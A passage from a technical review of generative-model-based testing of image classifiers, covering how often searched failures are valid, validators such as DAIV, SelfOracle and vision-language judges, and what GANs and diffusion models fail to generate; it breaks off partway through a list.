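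A more powerful generator doesn't always help. The diffusion model had the highest yield on pizzas and CIFAR-10 and the lowest on both digit tasks. Maryam and colleagues suggest that the digit images are too small and too uniform to benefit fully from the diffusion process.

The VAE's 64% on teddy bears represents only nine images out of 14. The classifier recognised just 14 of the VAE's 100 starting images as teddy bears, so the search began from a small group of unusually clear ones. The same diffusion method also yielded 86% on one ImageNet class and 53% on the other, which is a reason not to generalise from either to the remaining 998.

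#### Step size

The larger mutation step was a thousandth of the range of latent values, and the smaller one a ten-thousandth. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that the larger step damaged more images, though one would expect it to. The smaller step's overall yield was 271 out of 715, or 38%, not far above the larger step's 33%.

House numbers are an exception. The larger step raised reported misclassifications from 135 to 244, but confirmed failures stayed at 27. On handwritten digits, the larger step raised confirmed failures from 13 of 56 reported to 90 of 282.

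The comparison is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the algorithm doubles its step after every round without improvement and resets it after a success. After four unsuccessful rounds in a row, the smaller step exceeds the larger one's starting value.

#### Why the two studies' percentages differ

The validity figure is 90% for Sinvad's house numbers in the first study and 39% for the VAE's in the second (at the larger step). Part of the gap comes from how the studies count disputed images. Riccio and Tonella leave them out altogether. Maryam and colleagues also describe excluding them, but their percentages divide by all misclassified images, so a disputed image lowers the validity figure as much as an invalid one does.

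Counting Sinvad's images in the second way lowers its validity from 90% to 67% on house numbers and from 60% to 30% on pizzas. Its true-failure yields are about 56% on handwritten digits, 6% on house numbers and 25% on pizzas. These are within the range of the later study's results, though the classifiers and generators differ too much for a direct comparison. In both cases the yield is probably somewhat too low, because some disputed images are valid.

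### Why searching lowers validity

Bad images can be common in a list of failures even if the generator rarely makes them. The search minimises the classifier's confidence in the starting label, which can fall for three reasons that the score does not distinguish. The image may expose a real weakness in the classifier. It may contain a generator artefact, such as a smear or a broken outline, that makes it unreadable to anyone. Or the object may really have become something else.

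In the third case, an accurate classifier can even misdirect the search. As a 5 gradually turns into a 6, the classifier becomes steadily less confident that it is a 5. This gives the search a smooth slope to follow to an image that the classifier labels correctly. A real weakness may be a small, isolated region with no such slope leading to it.

The effect appears even without a search. Suppose a share $a$ of the generator's outputs are bad, meaning invalid or no longer of the intended class, and the test reports a share $b$ of these as failures. Suppose also that the classifier errs on a share $e$ of the good outputs. Then

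$$\text{yield} = \frac{(1-a)\,e}{(1-a)\,e + a\,b}.$$

Suppose 1% of a generator's outputs are bad and the test reports 90% of those as failures. If the classifier errs on 1% of good images, the yield (the share of reported failures that are valid) is 52%. Improving the classifier until it errs on only 0.1% of good images lowers the yield to 10%, although the generator hasn't changed. A search moves towards anything that lowers the score, so it raises both the share of bad outputs reported, $a$, and the error rate on good images, $e$. Whether the yield rises or falls depends on which of the two increases proportionally more.

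Riccio and Tonella mention an earlier human study of theirs that fits this account. In that study, the failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid when the tool tested a high-quality system than a low-quality one.

The results of Maryam and colleagues fit the formula less well. Their ImageNet classifier was the least accurate of the four, at 75%, and its tasks had the highest yields. But the classifier for handwritten digits was the most accurate, at 99.5%, yet it had a higher yield than the ones for house numbers and CIFAR-10. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the results neither confirm the formula nor count strongly against it.

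Both studies tested old kinds of network, including VGG, a design from 2014. If the account is right, a more accurate classifier would give a lower yield unless the generator and the search also improved.

The structure of the latent space can also lead to invalid images. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes the latent spaces of conventional GANs as entangled, which makes it hard to change one feature of an image without changing others. Thickening a digit's strokes, for example, might also close a gap and turn a 5 into a 6. Riccio and Tonella attribute invalid images to a lack of continuity in the latent space, but a continuous space can produce them too, such as images partway between a boot and a sandal.

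### Keeping the search close to ordinary images

A tester can try to keep $a$ low by holding the search near the centre of the latent space. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how much this helps with StyleGAN, a GAN that first turns its random input into a second latent vector $w$ whose entries are easier to control separately. They pulled each such vector towards the average vector $\bar{w}$, a standard trick known as truncation:

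$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1.$$

With $\psi = 1$ nothing changes. Smaller values give cleaner but more uniform images.

For each setting, they collected 25 images that had changed the classifier's answer. Two assessors saw each image with the name of its original class and answered whether it was a valid example of that class. A "yes" therefore meant that the assessor judged the image both valid and still in its original class, so the share of yeses measures the rate of true failures, at least among images that had passed an automatic screening.

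On handwritten digits, assessors accepted 44% of the images without truncation and 80% at $\psi = 0.6$. The average perceptual difference between the accepted images fell by about a fifth. On CIFAR-10, the share accepted rose from 52% to 68%. Clothing images had little room to improve, since assessors accepted 92% of them without truncation.

The trend is plausible, but the individual figures are noisy. As $\psi$ went from 1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, the shares for digits were 44, 48, 64, 56, 80 and 68%. Telling the assessors the intended class may also have made them more generous than people who had to pick one of ten digits. Merabishvili and colleagues warn that strong truncation can inflate validity by making the images too alike. Truncation also pulls every vector towards the average, which steers the search away from unusual images, some of which may be genuine failures.

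They also tried an adaptive version, which lowers $\psi$ step by step for each starting image and only as far as necessary. On digits, it needed 161 starting images to find its 25 candidates, against 455 at $\psi = 0.6$, and the accepted images were more varied. But the assessors accepted only 60% of the candidates, a lower share than at the best fixed setting. On CIFAR-10 they accepted 52%, the same as without truncation.

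Diffusion models have a comparable control, the guidance scale, which sets how closely an image follows the prompt. Maryam and colleagues used a scale of 3.5 for the starting images and 1.4 during the search. They say lower values loosen the connection to the prompt, so the search may have produced some images that don't match their labels.

### Staying near the starting image

Another option is to reward a wrong answer but penalise pixel changes from the starting image. Weissl and colleagues do this in HyNeA, their add-on for diffusion models. They compared HyNeA with the diffusion method of Maryam and colleagues and with Mimicry, a StyleGAN-based tool, on ten ImageNet classes. Unlike the two larger studies, theirs asked people to rate realism separately from whether the intended object was present.

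| Method | Label preservation | Realism (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 |
| Diffusion method of Maryam and colleagues | 46% | 0.44 |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 |

The differences are large, but the study is small and the researchers were testing their own tool. Only 20 people gave valid responses, and their agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They judged 20 images from HyNeA, 20 from Mimicry and 4 from the other diffusion method, which supported only two of the ten classes.

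The realism ratings also measure only how convincing a picture looks, not whether what it shows could occur in deployment.

Mimicry's low label preservation is partly due to its design. It mixes the latent vector of the starting image with one from the classifier's second most likely class, so the image drifts towards that class. Mimicry, described in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), is meant to find images on the boundary between two classes, where the classifier rates both about equally likely. The paper's human study therefore also measures "boundary preservation", which counts an image as a success if people see either class. Such an image can help a tester map where the classifier's answer changes, but it isn't evidence of a mistake if people can't tell which class it belongs to either.

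### Editing real photographs

Images keep their labels much more often when a tool edits existing photographs instead of searching a latent space for errors. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language and diffusion models to make such edits. In a Mechanical Turk study of 300 edited ImageNet images, only one no longer matched its label. This figure isn't directly comparable with the yields above, because a search picks out the images most likely to cause errors. But it suggests that diffusion models can change a picture a good deal without changing its subject.

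The same study looked at driving scenes, where the results depended on what the edit had to preserve. In the cases on which they agreed, assessors found that the edit had preserved the road 98.9% of the time, vehicles 100% of the time, and pedestrians 84.6% of the time (11 out of 13). The pedestrian sample is tiny, but an error of this kind would be serious in a driving test, because a car could be faulted for not stopping for a pedestrian whom the edit had removed.

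Gradual edits have no clear point at which the label is lost. *CNS-Bench* (2025) adds increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style to generated images, and its human annotators could answer "class", "partly class" or "not class". "Partly class" covers images that show some features of the object but lack important ones. If the only answers were yes and no, two careful people could easily disagree about such an image. One study would then exclude it from its percentages, while another would count it as invalid.

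## Generative models as judges of validity

A search can report failures much faster than people can check them. Testers therefore also use generative models as validators, which automatically accept or reject test inputs. A model trained on real images should reconstruct similar images accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so a validator treats a bad reconstruction as a sign that the test is invalid.

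### Two validators, step by step

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa introduced DAIV, or distribution-aware input validation, in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*.

1. Train a VAE on the same images as the classifier under test. Its decoder outputs a mean and a variance for each pixel instead of a finished picture.
2. Encode an image, draw a latent vector, and compute how probable the original image is under the decoder's output. This is the reconstruction fidelity.
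3. Choose an anomaly dataset, with images of the same size that show different things. Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing as anomalies for handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 photographs for house numbers.
4. Compute the fidelity of both sets and try many thresholds. Keep the one with the highest F-measure, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of rejected images that are anomalies and $R$ is the share of anomalies rejected.
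5. Reject any test whose fidelity is below that threshold.

DAIV's threshold for digits rejected only 0.3% of real digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothing. But testers more often need help judging smeared and half-formed digits than telling digits from clothing, and DAIV uses no smeared or half-formed digits to set its threshold.

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) describe SelfOracle, which they built to warn of trouble while a simulated car is driving. It needs no anomaly dataset.

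1. Train an autoencoder on images from normal driving.
2. For each training image, compute the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between its pixels and those of the reconstruction.
3. Fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve over the positive numbers, to these errors.
4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$ and set the threshold to $\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted curve.
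5. Raise an alarm when the error exceeds $\theta$. The driving version averages the error over several frames, so that one odd frame doesn't trigger it.

In their worked example, the fitted curve has a shape parameter of 15, so allowing a 1% false-alarm rate sets the threshold at about 1.7 times the average error. The false-alarm rate limits how many ordinary images SelfOracle rejects, but not how many bad ones it accepts. For one driving network, lowering the rate from 5% to 1% cut the share of crashes and road departures that SelfOracle predicted from 76% to 55%. Stocco and Calzana found that it predicted almost nothing at rates below 1%.

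### What DAIV rejected

Dola and colleagues applied DAIV to three test generators that don't use generative models. DeepXplore changes the lighting of an image or covers parts of it, DLFuzz adds faint noise, and DeepConcolic constructs inputs that activate particular neurons. Across eight digit classifiers, DAIV rejected 42% of the tests on average, including every test from DeepConcolic. On handwritten digits, it rejected over 90% of the DeepXplore tests with a patch over part of the image, but under 1% of those with blacked-out squares.

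Invalid tests can also make testing look more thorough than it is. Some testers decide when they have tested enough by measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a set level in at least one test. In one network of 52 neurons, the first 100 DeepXplore tests that DAIV accepted activated 36 neurons (69%), and adding the first 100 that it rejected raised the count to 42 (81%). Across all the networks, tools and four coverage measures, the rejected tests reached at least as much coverage as the accepted ones 72% of the time. A neural network processes valid and invalid images with many of the same neurons, whereas invalid input to ordinary software mostly exercises error-checking code.

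This criticism holds only if DAIV's verdicts are right. If people can read the rejected digits, the extra coverage is legitimate. The verdicts also changed a good deal when Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. Both models separated digits from clothing with an F-measure of 0.99. But the VAE had rejected 36 to 46% of DLFuzz's digits for three of the classifiers and under 1% for the fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. Good performance on the anomaly dataset is therefore a poor guide to how many tests a validator will reject.

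Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's fidelity measure to the score that DeepXplore maximises. The new version produced over five times as many handwritten digits that the VAE accepted, and the average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same VAE was used to guide the search and to evaluate its results, so the gain shows only that the search got better at producing inputs the VAE accepts.

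### Comparison with people

Riccio and Tonella ran two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, on the images that their human assessors judged. The validators agreed with the assessors 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But the assessors accepted most of the images, so a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged over tools and tasks in the same way.

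The table adds up their published counts for the three tasks, leaving out images on which the assessors disagreed.

| Source of the tests | Invalid images rejected by DAIV | Invalid images rejected by SelfOracle | Valid images rejected by DAIV | Valid images rejected by SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative models (Sinvad, Feature Perturbations) | 0 of 26 | 0 of 26 | 11 of 343 | 0 of 343 |
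| Pixel changes (DeepXplore, DLFuzz) | 10 of 39 | 0 of 39 | 155 of 334 | 61 of 334 |
| Redrawn curves (DeepJanus) | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 50 of 142 | 46 of 142 |

Neither validator rejected any of the invalid images from the tools that search a generative model. This may be because the generator and validator have learned the same textures and colours, so the validator can easily reconstruct an invalid image made from them. Both validators rejected DeepJanus's invalid images, but only because they rejected nearly all of its house-number images.

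DAIV accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, while people accepted every one on which they agreed. (For SelfOracle, one of the paper's tables gives 85% and another implies 100%.) The original digits have a completely black background, so faint noise that hardly bothers a person can greatly lower the fidelity. DeepJanus's house numbers are black-and-white outlines, unlike the colour photographs in the training data. People judged 61% of these outlines valid, but DAIV accepted none and SelfOracle accepted only one, which people had judged invalid.

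On ImageNet, the validators made the opposite error and accepted everything, including Sinvad's incoherent patchworks. Riccio and Tonella argue that this happened because the VAE had learned so many small visual features from this varied dataset that it could rebuild almost any image from them. DAIV's anomaly dataset didn't help because it consisted of celebrity photographs, which share many of those features, so no threshold separated the two datasets well.

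SelfOracle matched human judgments better than DAIV on both digit tasks, but this may be partly because it was set to be lenient. Riccio and Tonella set its false-alarm rate to 0.01%, a hundredth of the lowest rate that Stocco and Calzana found useful for driving. A lenient validator will match human judgments whenever people accept most of the images.

Neither validator checks the label. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, although most no longer showed a 5.

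One could defend some of the rejections on grounds of realism, since Riccio and Tonella note that noise like DLFuzz's rarely occurs unless a camera malfunctions. But a VAE that rejects a digit because its background isn't perfectly black would probably also reject a real digit on grey paper.

### A shared blind spot

Write $V$ for the valid set, $R$ for the generator's range and $A$ for the set of scenarios the validator accepts. The search already misses $V \setminus R$, and if the tester keeps only the accepted outputs, it misses at least

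$$V \setminus (R \cap A) \supseteq V \setminus R.$$

A validator can remove false failures, but it can't add missing scenarios. To find those, the tester needs another source, such as photographs from users.

A validator that learned from the same data as the generator may reject valid scenarios that the data lacked. In the earlier example, the training data lacked barred sevens. When a real one arrives in the post, the VAE is likely to rebuild it badly, which leads the validator to reject it. Both models then exclude barred sevens, but their agreement is weak evidence that barred sevens are invalid, because both learned from data with the same omission.

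The omission can also distort coverage estimates. In the earlier toy count, the generator could output 800 of 1,000 valid scenarios. Suppose the tester obtains the other 200 from users but runs them through a validator that rejects 90%. Only 20 remain, so the generator appears to cover 800 of 820 valid scenarios, or about 98%, when it really covers 80%.

The generator and the validator don't have all the same gaps. If the data do contain barred sevens and a GAN has dropped them, a VAE trained on the same data may still accept them, which lets the tester see what the GAN left out. A validator may also accept images unlike anything in its training data, as happens on ImageNet. Dola and colleagues chose their datasets partly to avoid pairs of datasets for which the model assigns a high density to unfamiliar images.

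Dola and colleagues also suggest a design in which the shared gap would do less harm. The deployed system would include the validator and return an error for any image the validator rejects, so a barred seven would go to a human sorter instead of the wrong town. Testing the classifier only on accepted images is then reasonable, as long as someone tests the validator on a much wider set. But the argument works only if the deployed system has the filter and can safely refuse an input, as a postal machine can by putting an envelope aside. A moving car has to respond even when the scene is unfamiliar.

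### Learning validity from people

Another answer is to train the validator on human verdicts. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, did this with SmartInside AI, a company whose software detects faults in photographs of power equipment. To test how the software would perform in Canadian weather, the company used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to photographs from South Korea. After the researchers dropped the images on which their two labellers disagreed, only 54% of the remaining edited images were valid. The company's experts also checked that a cracked insulator, for example, was still cracked after the edit, so "valid" here includes label preservation.

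The validator, HiL-TV, is a small classifier that compares each edited image with its original using 13 similarity measures. It first trains on pairs that people have labelled, then labels the remaining pairs for which its confidence is high enough. A person labels a random sample of the rest, the classifier retrains, and the cycle repeats until every pair is labelled.

| Images | Share labelled by people for 96% accuracy | Share labelled by people for 99% accuracy |
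|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 19.5% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 82.1% |

The accuracies include the images that people labelled, all of which count as correct. In the case that needed the most human labelling, the software labelled only 17.9% of the images, so an overall error of 1% means it got about 6% of those wrong.

The study also gives reason to doubt reconstruction error as a measure of validity. The correlation between the VAE's error and the human verdicts was 0.02 for power equipment and −0.09 for CIFAR-10. Ghobari and colleagues mainly blame their use of one VAE design for both datasets. No other measure was reliable on its own either. The best one for power equipment, which compares high-level features of the two images, had a correlation of 0.78 on that dataset but 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

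HiL-TV partly escapes the shared blind spot, because it can accept images of heavy snow even if the training photographs contain nothing like it. It needs an original image for comparison, so it suits edited photographs better than images generated from a random latent vector. People also label only the candidates they are given, so if these all come from one generator, the labels contain no information about what that generator leaves out.

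### Vision-language models as judges

Testers can also judge validity with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can check what an image shows as well as whether the image looks familiar. *VisionFoundry* (2026) uses one to filter generated training images. In one case, the model rejected an image because a shopping cart faced the lower-right corner instead of the lower-left corner given in the description. DAIV and SelfOracle couldn't make that check because they don't take the description as input.

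In one audited run, the model rejected 40 of 140 images, and its verdicts agreed with a manual check at a Cohen's kappa of 0.794 (1 is perfect agreement). If the person checking rejected a similar share, the two disagreed on about a dozen images. *VisionFoundry* treats the kappa as indicative because it comes from a single run.

Other papers use the model only as a first filter. To build a collection of doctored photographs, *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* (2026) had the model Qwen3 score each image from 0 to 10 and kept those that scored at least 9. Ten human experts then removed the images that still looked unrealistic.

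A vision-language model has usually learned from far more varied images than a generator trained on digits, so it may well recognise a barred seven that the generator never produces. This advantage shrinks when the generator is a large model trained on similar images from the web.

A model's judgments can change with irrelevant content in the prompt. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, asked 13 models to label 200 sentences, each containing a phrase with both a literal and a figurative reading. The guidelines told the models to decide from the sentence alone, but adding an image still changed some of the labels. When the labels differed between two opposing images, only 37% of them moved towards the reading shown. Agreement with people stayed the same, so an average agreement score would not have revealed the instability. The effect appeared in all 13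 models, though it was smaller in the seven that passed a test for replacing human annotators. The models were labelling text, so this is only indirect evidence about image validation. Even so, a tester who has checked a judge against people under one prompt should check it again if the prompt's other contents change.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) checks a judge more directly, by introducing a controlled error into a correct output and seeing whether the judge accounts for it. A tester could do the same with valid test images, for instance by removing a pedestrian from a street scene whose label still includes one.

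In *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism of Driving Scenarios*, Wu, Lu and Arrieta (2025) alter driving scenarios and ask language models to judge how realistic the variants are. The models differed in how robust their judgements were. Wu and colleagues also propose using such judgements as an objective to guide scenario generation. That could keep a search from wasting time on absurd traffic, but it would also reward scenarios that the judge wrongly rates as realistic. The tester would then need people, or a judge not used in the search, to check the results.

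## What a search in latent space cannot reach

Premise 2 was that the search never tests what the generator cannot output. How much a tester misses as a result depends on how far the generator can go beyond its training data and how much of that data it leaves out.

### Two searches for the same shapes

In *Expressivity of Parameterized and Data-driven Representations in Quality Diversity Search*, Hagg, Berns and colleagues (2021) tested the premise on simple two-dimensional shapes. A small program draws each shape from 16 numbers, which set the positions of eight control points around a centre. The program joins the points with a smooth curve and renders the result on a 64-by-64 pixel grid. Researchers can therefore compare a search over every shape the program can draw with a search through a VAE trained on some of them, which they can't do for photographs of streets because nobody has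 such a program for them.

The first experiment measured how well a VAE draws shapes that were missing from its training data. Hagg and colleagues drew a base shape at 16 sizes and 16 angles, which gave 256 images. They trained one VAE on all of them and three more on sets with some of the images left out.

- In the recombination set, the gap was in the middle of both ranges. Medium sizes at medium angles were missing, but medium sizes still appeared at other angles.
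- In the interpolation set, the gap ran right across, so that (for example) no medium-sized shape appeared at any angle.
- In the extrapolation set, one end of a range was missing, such as all the largest shapes.

They did this for five base shapes and three sizes of latent space, then passed the missing shapes through each VAE and counted the wrong pixels. The error was lowest for shapes seen in training, higher for recombination and interpolation, and highest for extrapolation. The encoder still placed the extrapolated shapes at sensible distances from the others, so the VAE could tell apart shapes it couldn't draw properly.

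In the second experiment, which is closer to testing, Hagg and colleagues trained a VAE on 512 random shapes, then ran the same quality-diversity search twice, once changing the shapes' 16 parameters and once changing the latent vector. Both searches used the VAE to measure how similar two shapes were, rewarded symmetry, and kept 512 shapes. The researchers repeated this 10 times for VAEs with 8, 16 and 32 latent dimensions.

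The parameter search found a significantly more diverse set of shapes at every latent size, even at 32, where the latent search had twice as many numbers to vary as the parameter search. The latent search found more symmetrical shapes. When Hagg and colleagues trained a new VAE on the varied shapes from the parameter search and ran both searches again, the gap narrowed but remained significant. A tester who has only a generator can't do the same, because the better training data came from a search outside the latent space.

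Hagg and colleagues recommend using the latent space to measure similarity, and searching the parameters whenever a parametric encoding is available. This seems like good advice for a driving simulator with explicit settings for roads and weather. Photographs have no such encoding, and Hagg and colleagues accept that a latent space learned from a large image collection may offer enough variety for some uses.

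This result has other limits. The shapes are simple, the only generator is a VAE, and nobody was looking for failures, so it is unclear whether the extra shapes would have exposed any. The parameter search could produce diverse shapes without losing validity because every setting of the 16 parameters gives a valid shape, whereas many settings in the robot kitchen from the first section give impossible scenes. Both searches also took random steps of the same nominal size in spaces that may have different scales, so part of the gap could come from a slower search rather than a narrower range.

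### How far newer models extrapolate

Diffusion models show a similar pattern. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models from scratch on drawings of simple objects. They gave each model the desired size, position, angle or number of objects as an explicit input and measured whether its drawings matched.

| Property | Training range | Correct on new values inside the range | Correct outside the range |
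|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | central square, 36 pixels wide | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of objects | 2 to 7 | not tested | 52.5% |

The averages obscure a fairly sharp cutoff. Every model drew circles reliably up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference, because the extra images came from the same range.

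Sethi and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, and the results varied most for rotation. Four models drew every unseen angle accurately, while three broke down near 0°, the angle farthest from the training data. Two generators with the same design and training data can therefore differ in what they are able to draw, and a tester who has only one of them cannot tell whether it has such gaps.

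Running diffusion in a compressed space, as many image generators do, made extrapolation worse. Accuracy outside the range fell to 7.1% for size and to zero for position. The compressed version gave the network only 16 pieces per image, which may be part of the cause, since accuracy on size recovered to 36.1% with 64 pieces.

These are toy models, and a commercial generator is trained on far more sizes and positions. But the researchers also tested eight pre-trained text-to-image models. None followed the requested size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time. A latent search may do even worse, because it usually varies the noise and doesn't prompt for anything outside the training range.

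Video models have a related weakness. Kang et al. (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, found that such models handled new cases by mimicking the closest training example, which they matched first by colour, then by size, velocity and shape. A simulator built on a video model that behaves this way might show an unusually fast vehicle moving at a familiar speed. Kang et al. conclude that scaling alone won't make video models discover physical laws.

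Many of the scenarios testers worry about are new combinations of familiar things, such as an elephant on a motorway. Recombination was one of the easier tasks for the VAE of Hagg and colleagues, but its training data surrounded the gap on all sides. It is harder if the data contain each change only by itself. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of ordinary scenes, $p_1$ that of scenes with fog, and $p_2$ that of scenes with an elephant. If the two changes act independently, the distribution of scenes with both is

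$$p(x) \propto \frac{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

Diffusion models learn, at each noise level, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. To generate a foggy scene with an elephant, a common shortcut is to add the directions for fog and elephant and subtract the one for ordinary scenes. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) identify two errors in this shortcut. The combined direction is not quite right at intermediate noise levels, which recent methods can correct. The learned directions are also inaccurate where training data were sparse, and a foggy scene with an elephant is rare among foggy scenes, elephant scenes and ordinary scenes alike. In their experiments, the second error was often the larger one, and correcting the first could even make the images worse. They conjecture that in some settings no adjustment at generation time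 can fix the problem efficiently. The conjecture applies to standard models trained on a limited set of conditions, so it doesn't rule out success with models trained on many combinations. In experiments by Sethi and colleagues, training on more distinct combinations helped more than training on more images of each.

### Objects that GANs drop

A generator can also miss things that are in its training data. A continuous generator must either fill the gaps between separate clusters in the data or drop some of the clusters. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) showed what the GANs of the time dropped.

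"Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate" compared how much area each class of object covered in 10,000 real photographs and 10,000 generated images, using a segmentation network that labels every pixel with one of 336 classes. A GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several kinds of furniture. StyleGAN, the best of the three designs tested, got beds and curtains right but still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

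They also combined these differences into one distance. For bedrooms, it was 428 for the oldest GAN design, 85 for the next and 23 for StyleGAN, while two samples of real photographs differed by about 6. The GANs were improving quickly, but the best one's images were still clearly distinguishable from real photographs.

Low counts alone don't show that a generator can't draw an object. To test this, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest image the GAN could make. This search, called inversion, is hard for a deep network, so a poor match may only mean that the search got stuck. They therefore inverted only the later layers. These layers can produce every image the whole generator can, so if they can't produce an image, the whole generator can't either.

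In a first test, the method reproduced the GAN's own images almost perfectly. With real photographs, people and fences disappeared from the reconstructions. This is good evidence that the GAN couldn't generate them, but it isn't proof, because the search stayed close to the internal values that the GAN normally produces.

The GAN left these objects out rather than drawing them badly. The scenes still look plausible, so a tester who looks through the outputs sees nothing wrong. Training may encourage this, since the discriminator judges individual images and a church scene can look realistic without visitors. Rarity doesn't fully explain the omissions, because the church model neglected people while drawing rarer things such as fountains, and Bau and colleagues could not say why.

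### Rare content in diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation, and the best ones leave out less of the variety found in real images. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) also measures image generators, comparing the diversity of 20,000 generated images with that of real ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The real photographs scored 54.2. Two diffusion models, DiT-XL-2 and LDM, scored 50.0 and 47.9, while BigGAN, a GAN, scored 17.0. An older diffusion model, ADM, scored only 22.5, so using diffusion doesn't guarantee diversity.

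A generator that scores 92% of the real diversity may well be missing the unusual cases that a tester needs. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) found that every standard generator they compared with real data was less diverse, across several image collections. They trace part of the gap to the finite training set. Something that occurs once in 100,000 images has a 37% chance of being absent from a random collection of 100,000, and a generator can't learn it from a collection that lacks it. When they trained StyleGAN-XL on a tenth of ImageNet, its outputs became much less diverse.

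Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for missing content in much the same way as the GAN study, but in finer detail, in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They had four diffusion models generate images from the captions of 10,000 photographs. They then used a separate network to break each real and generated image down into 32,000 learned concepts, and compared how strongly each concept appeared in the two sets. All four models suppressed concepts more than they exaggerated them, and rare concepts tended to deviate most. Some of the missing content was ordinary, such as bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents.

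Some gaps appeared in all four models and others in just one. For example, only Kandinsky failed to draw pans. The pattern of deviations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with that in its successor, 2.1, but only at 0.41 and 0.46 with those in the two unrelated models. The models are now old. Bohacek and colleagues warn that 10,000 images may be too few to capture the rarest concepts and that their method misses any concept its networks represent poorly.

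Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that SDXL and FLUX-schnell generally struggle to give objects unusual attributes. Special methods help, but *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) reports that its method may still fail when a concept lies far outside what the model has learned. A model can also generate images of a rare class but capture very little of its variety. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) shows that a standard diffusion model produces near-copies of its few training images for such classes.

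#### Guidance and fast generators

Two common settings make the range of likely outputs narrower. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, measured this by drawing up to 256 images per prompt and asking whether at least one of the first $k$ was correct. If a single draw succeeds with probability $q$, which differs between prompts, the average success rate is

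$$\mathrm{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - (1-q)^k\right].$$

One model might always succeed on half the prompts and never on the rest, while another succeeds 10% of the time on every prompt. With one draw per prompt, the first model's success rate is 50% and the second's is 10%. With ten draws, the first still succeeds on 50% of prompts, but the second succeeds at least once on about 65%. A tester searching for unusual scenes would prefer the second model.

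The first setting is the guidance scale. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, strong guidance gave the best results for one draw but fell behind as the number of draws grew. With strong guidance, more prompts succeeded reliably, but more also never succeeded.

The second is distillation, in which developers train a fast "student" model to imitate a slower "teacher". Using the student saves time in a search that runs a generator thousands of times. Wang and colleagues compared five student-teacher pairs on four benchmarks. With one draw, the student was ahead in all 20 comparisons, but with more draws the teacher overtook it in 16 of them.

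The training objective seems to matter. One kind penalises the student mainly for images that the teacher wouldn't make, by minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}) = \sum_x p_{\text{student}}(x) \ln \frac{p_{\text{student}}(x)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}.$$

If 1% of the teacher's images show pedestrians with umbrellas, a student that never generates such images but copies everything else in proportion incurs a penalty of only $\ln(1/0.99) \approx 0.01$. If the two distributions were swapped in the formula, the penalty would be infinite. Methods that instead teach the student to follow the teacher's denoising path kept more of the variety, and the one student that stayed ahead on all four benchmarks used such a method.

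### Why a diverse archive doesn't settle the matter

A well-filled grid from a quality-diversity search doesn't necessarily show that the tester has covered the possibilities. In the Mario study, for example, all the searches used the same GAN, so comparing them can't show how many of the empty cells the GAN could have filled.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), which describes a widely used form of this search, notes that a cell may stay empty because no input maps to it. When the search runs over a task's own parameters, this means the task has no case that fits the cell, but in a latent space it may only mean that the generator cannot produce one.

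*Two is Better Than One* (2023) gives a concrete picture of such a grid. It sorts test roads for a self-driving system by their number of turns and their sharpest curve, and keeps the road with the worst driving in each cell. Suppose a tester used this grid with a generator trained on maps of real roads, recorded only the failures, and found none among roads with three turns and a very sharp curve. There are three explanations:

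- The car handles all such roads, or no such road is possible.
- The search was too short to find a failure that the generator can produce.
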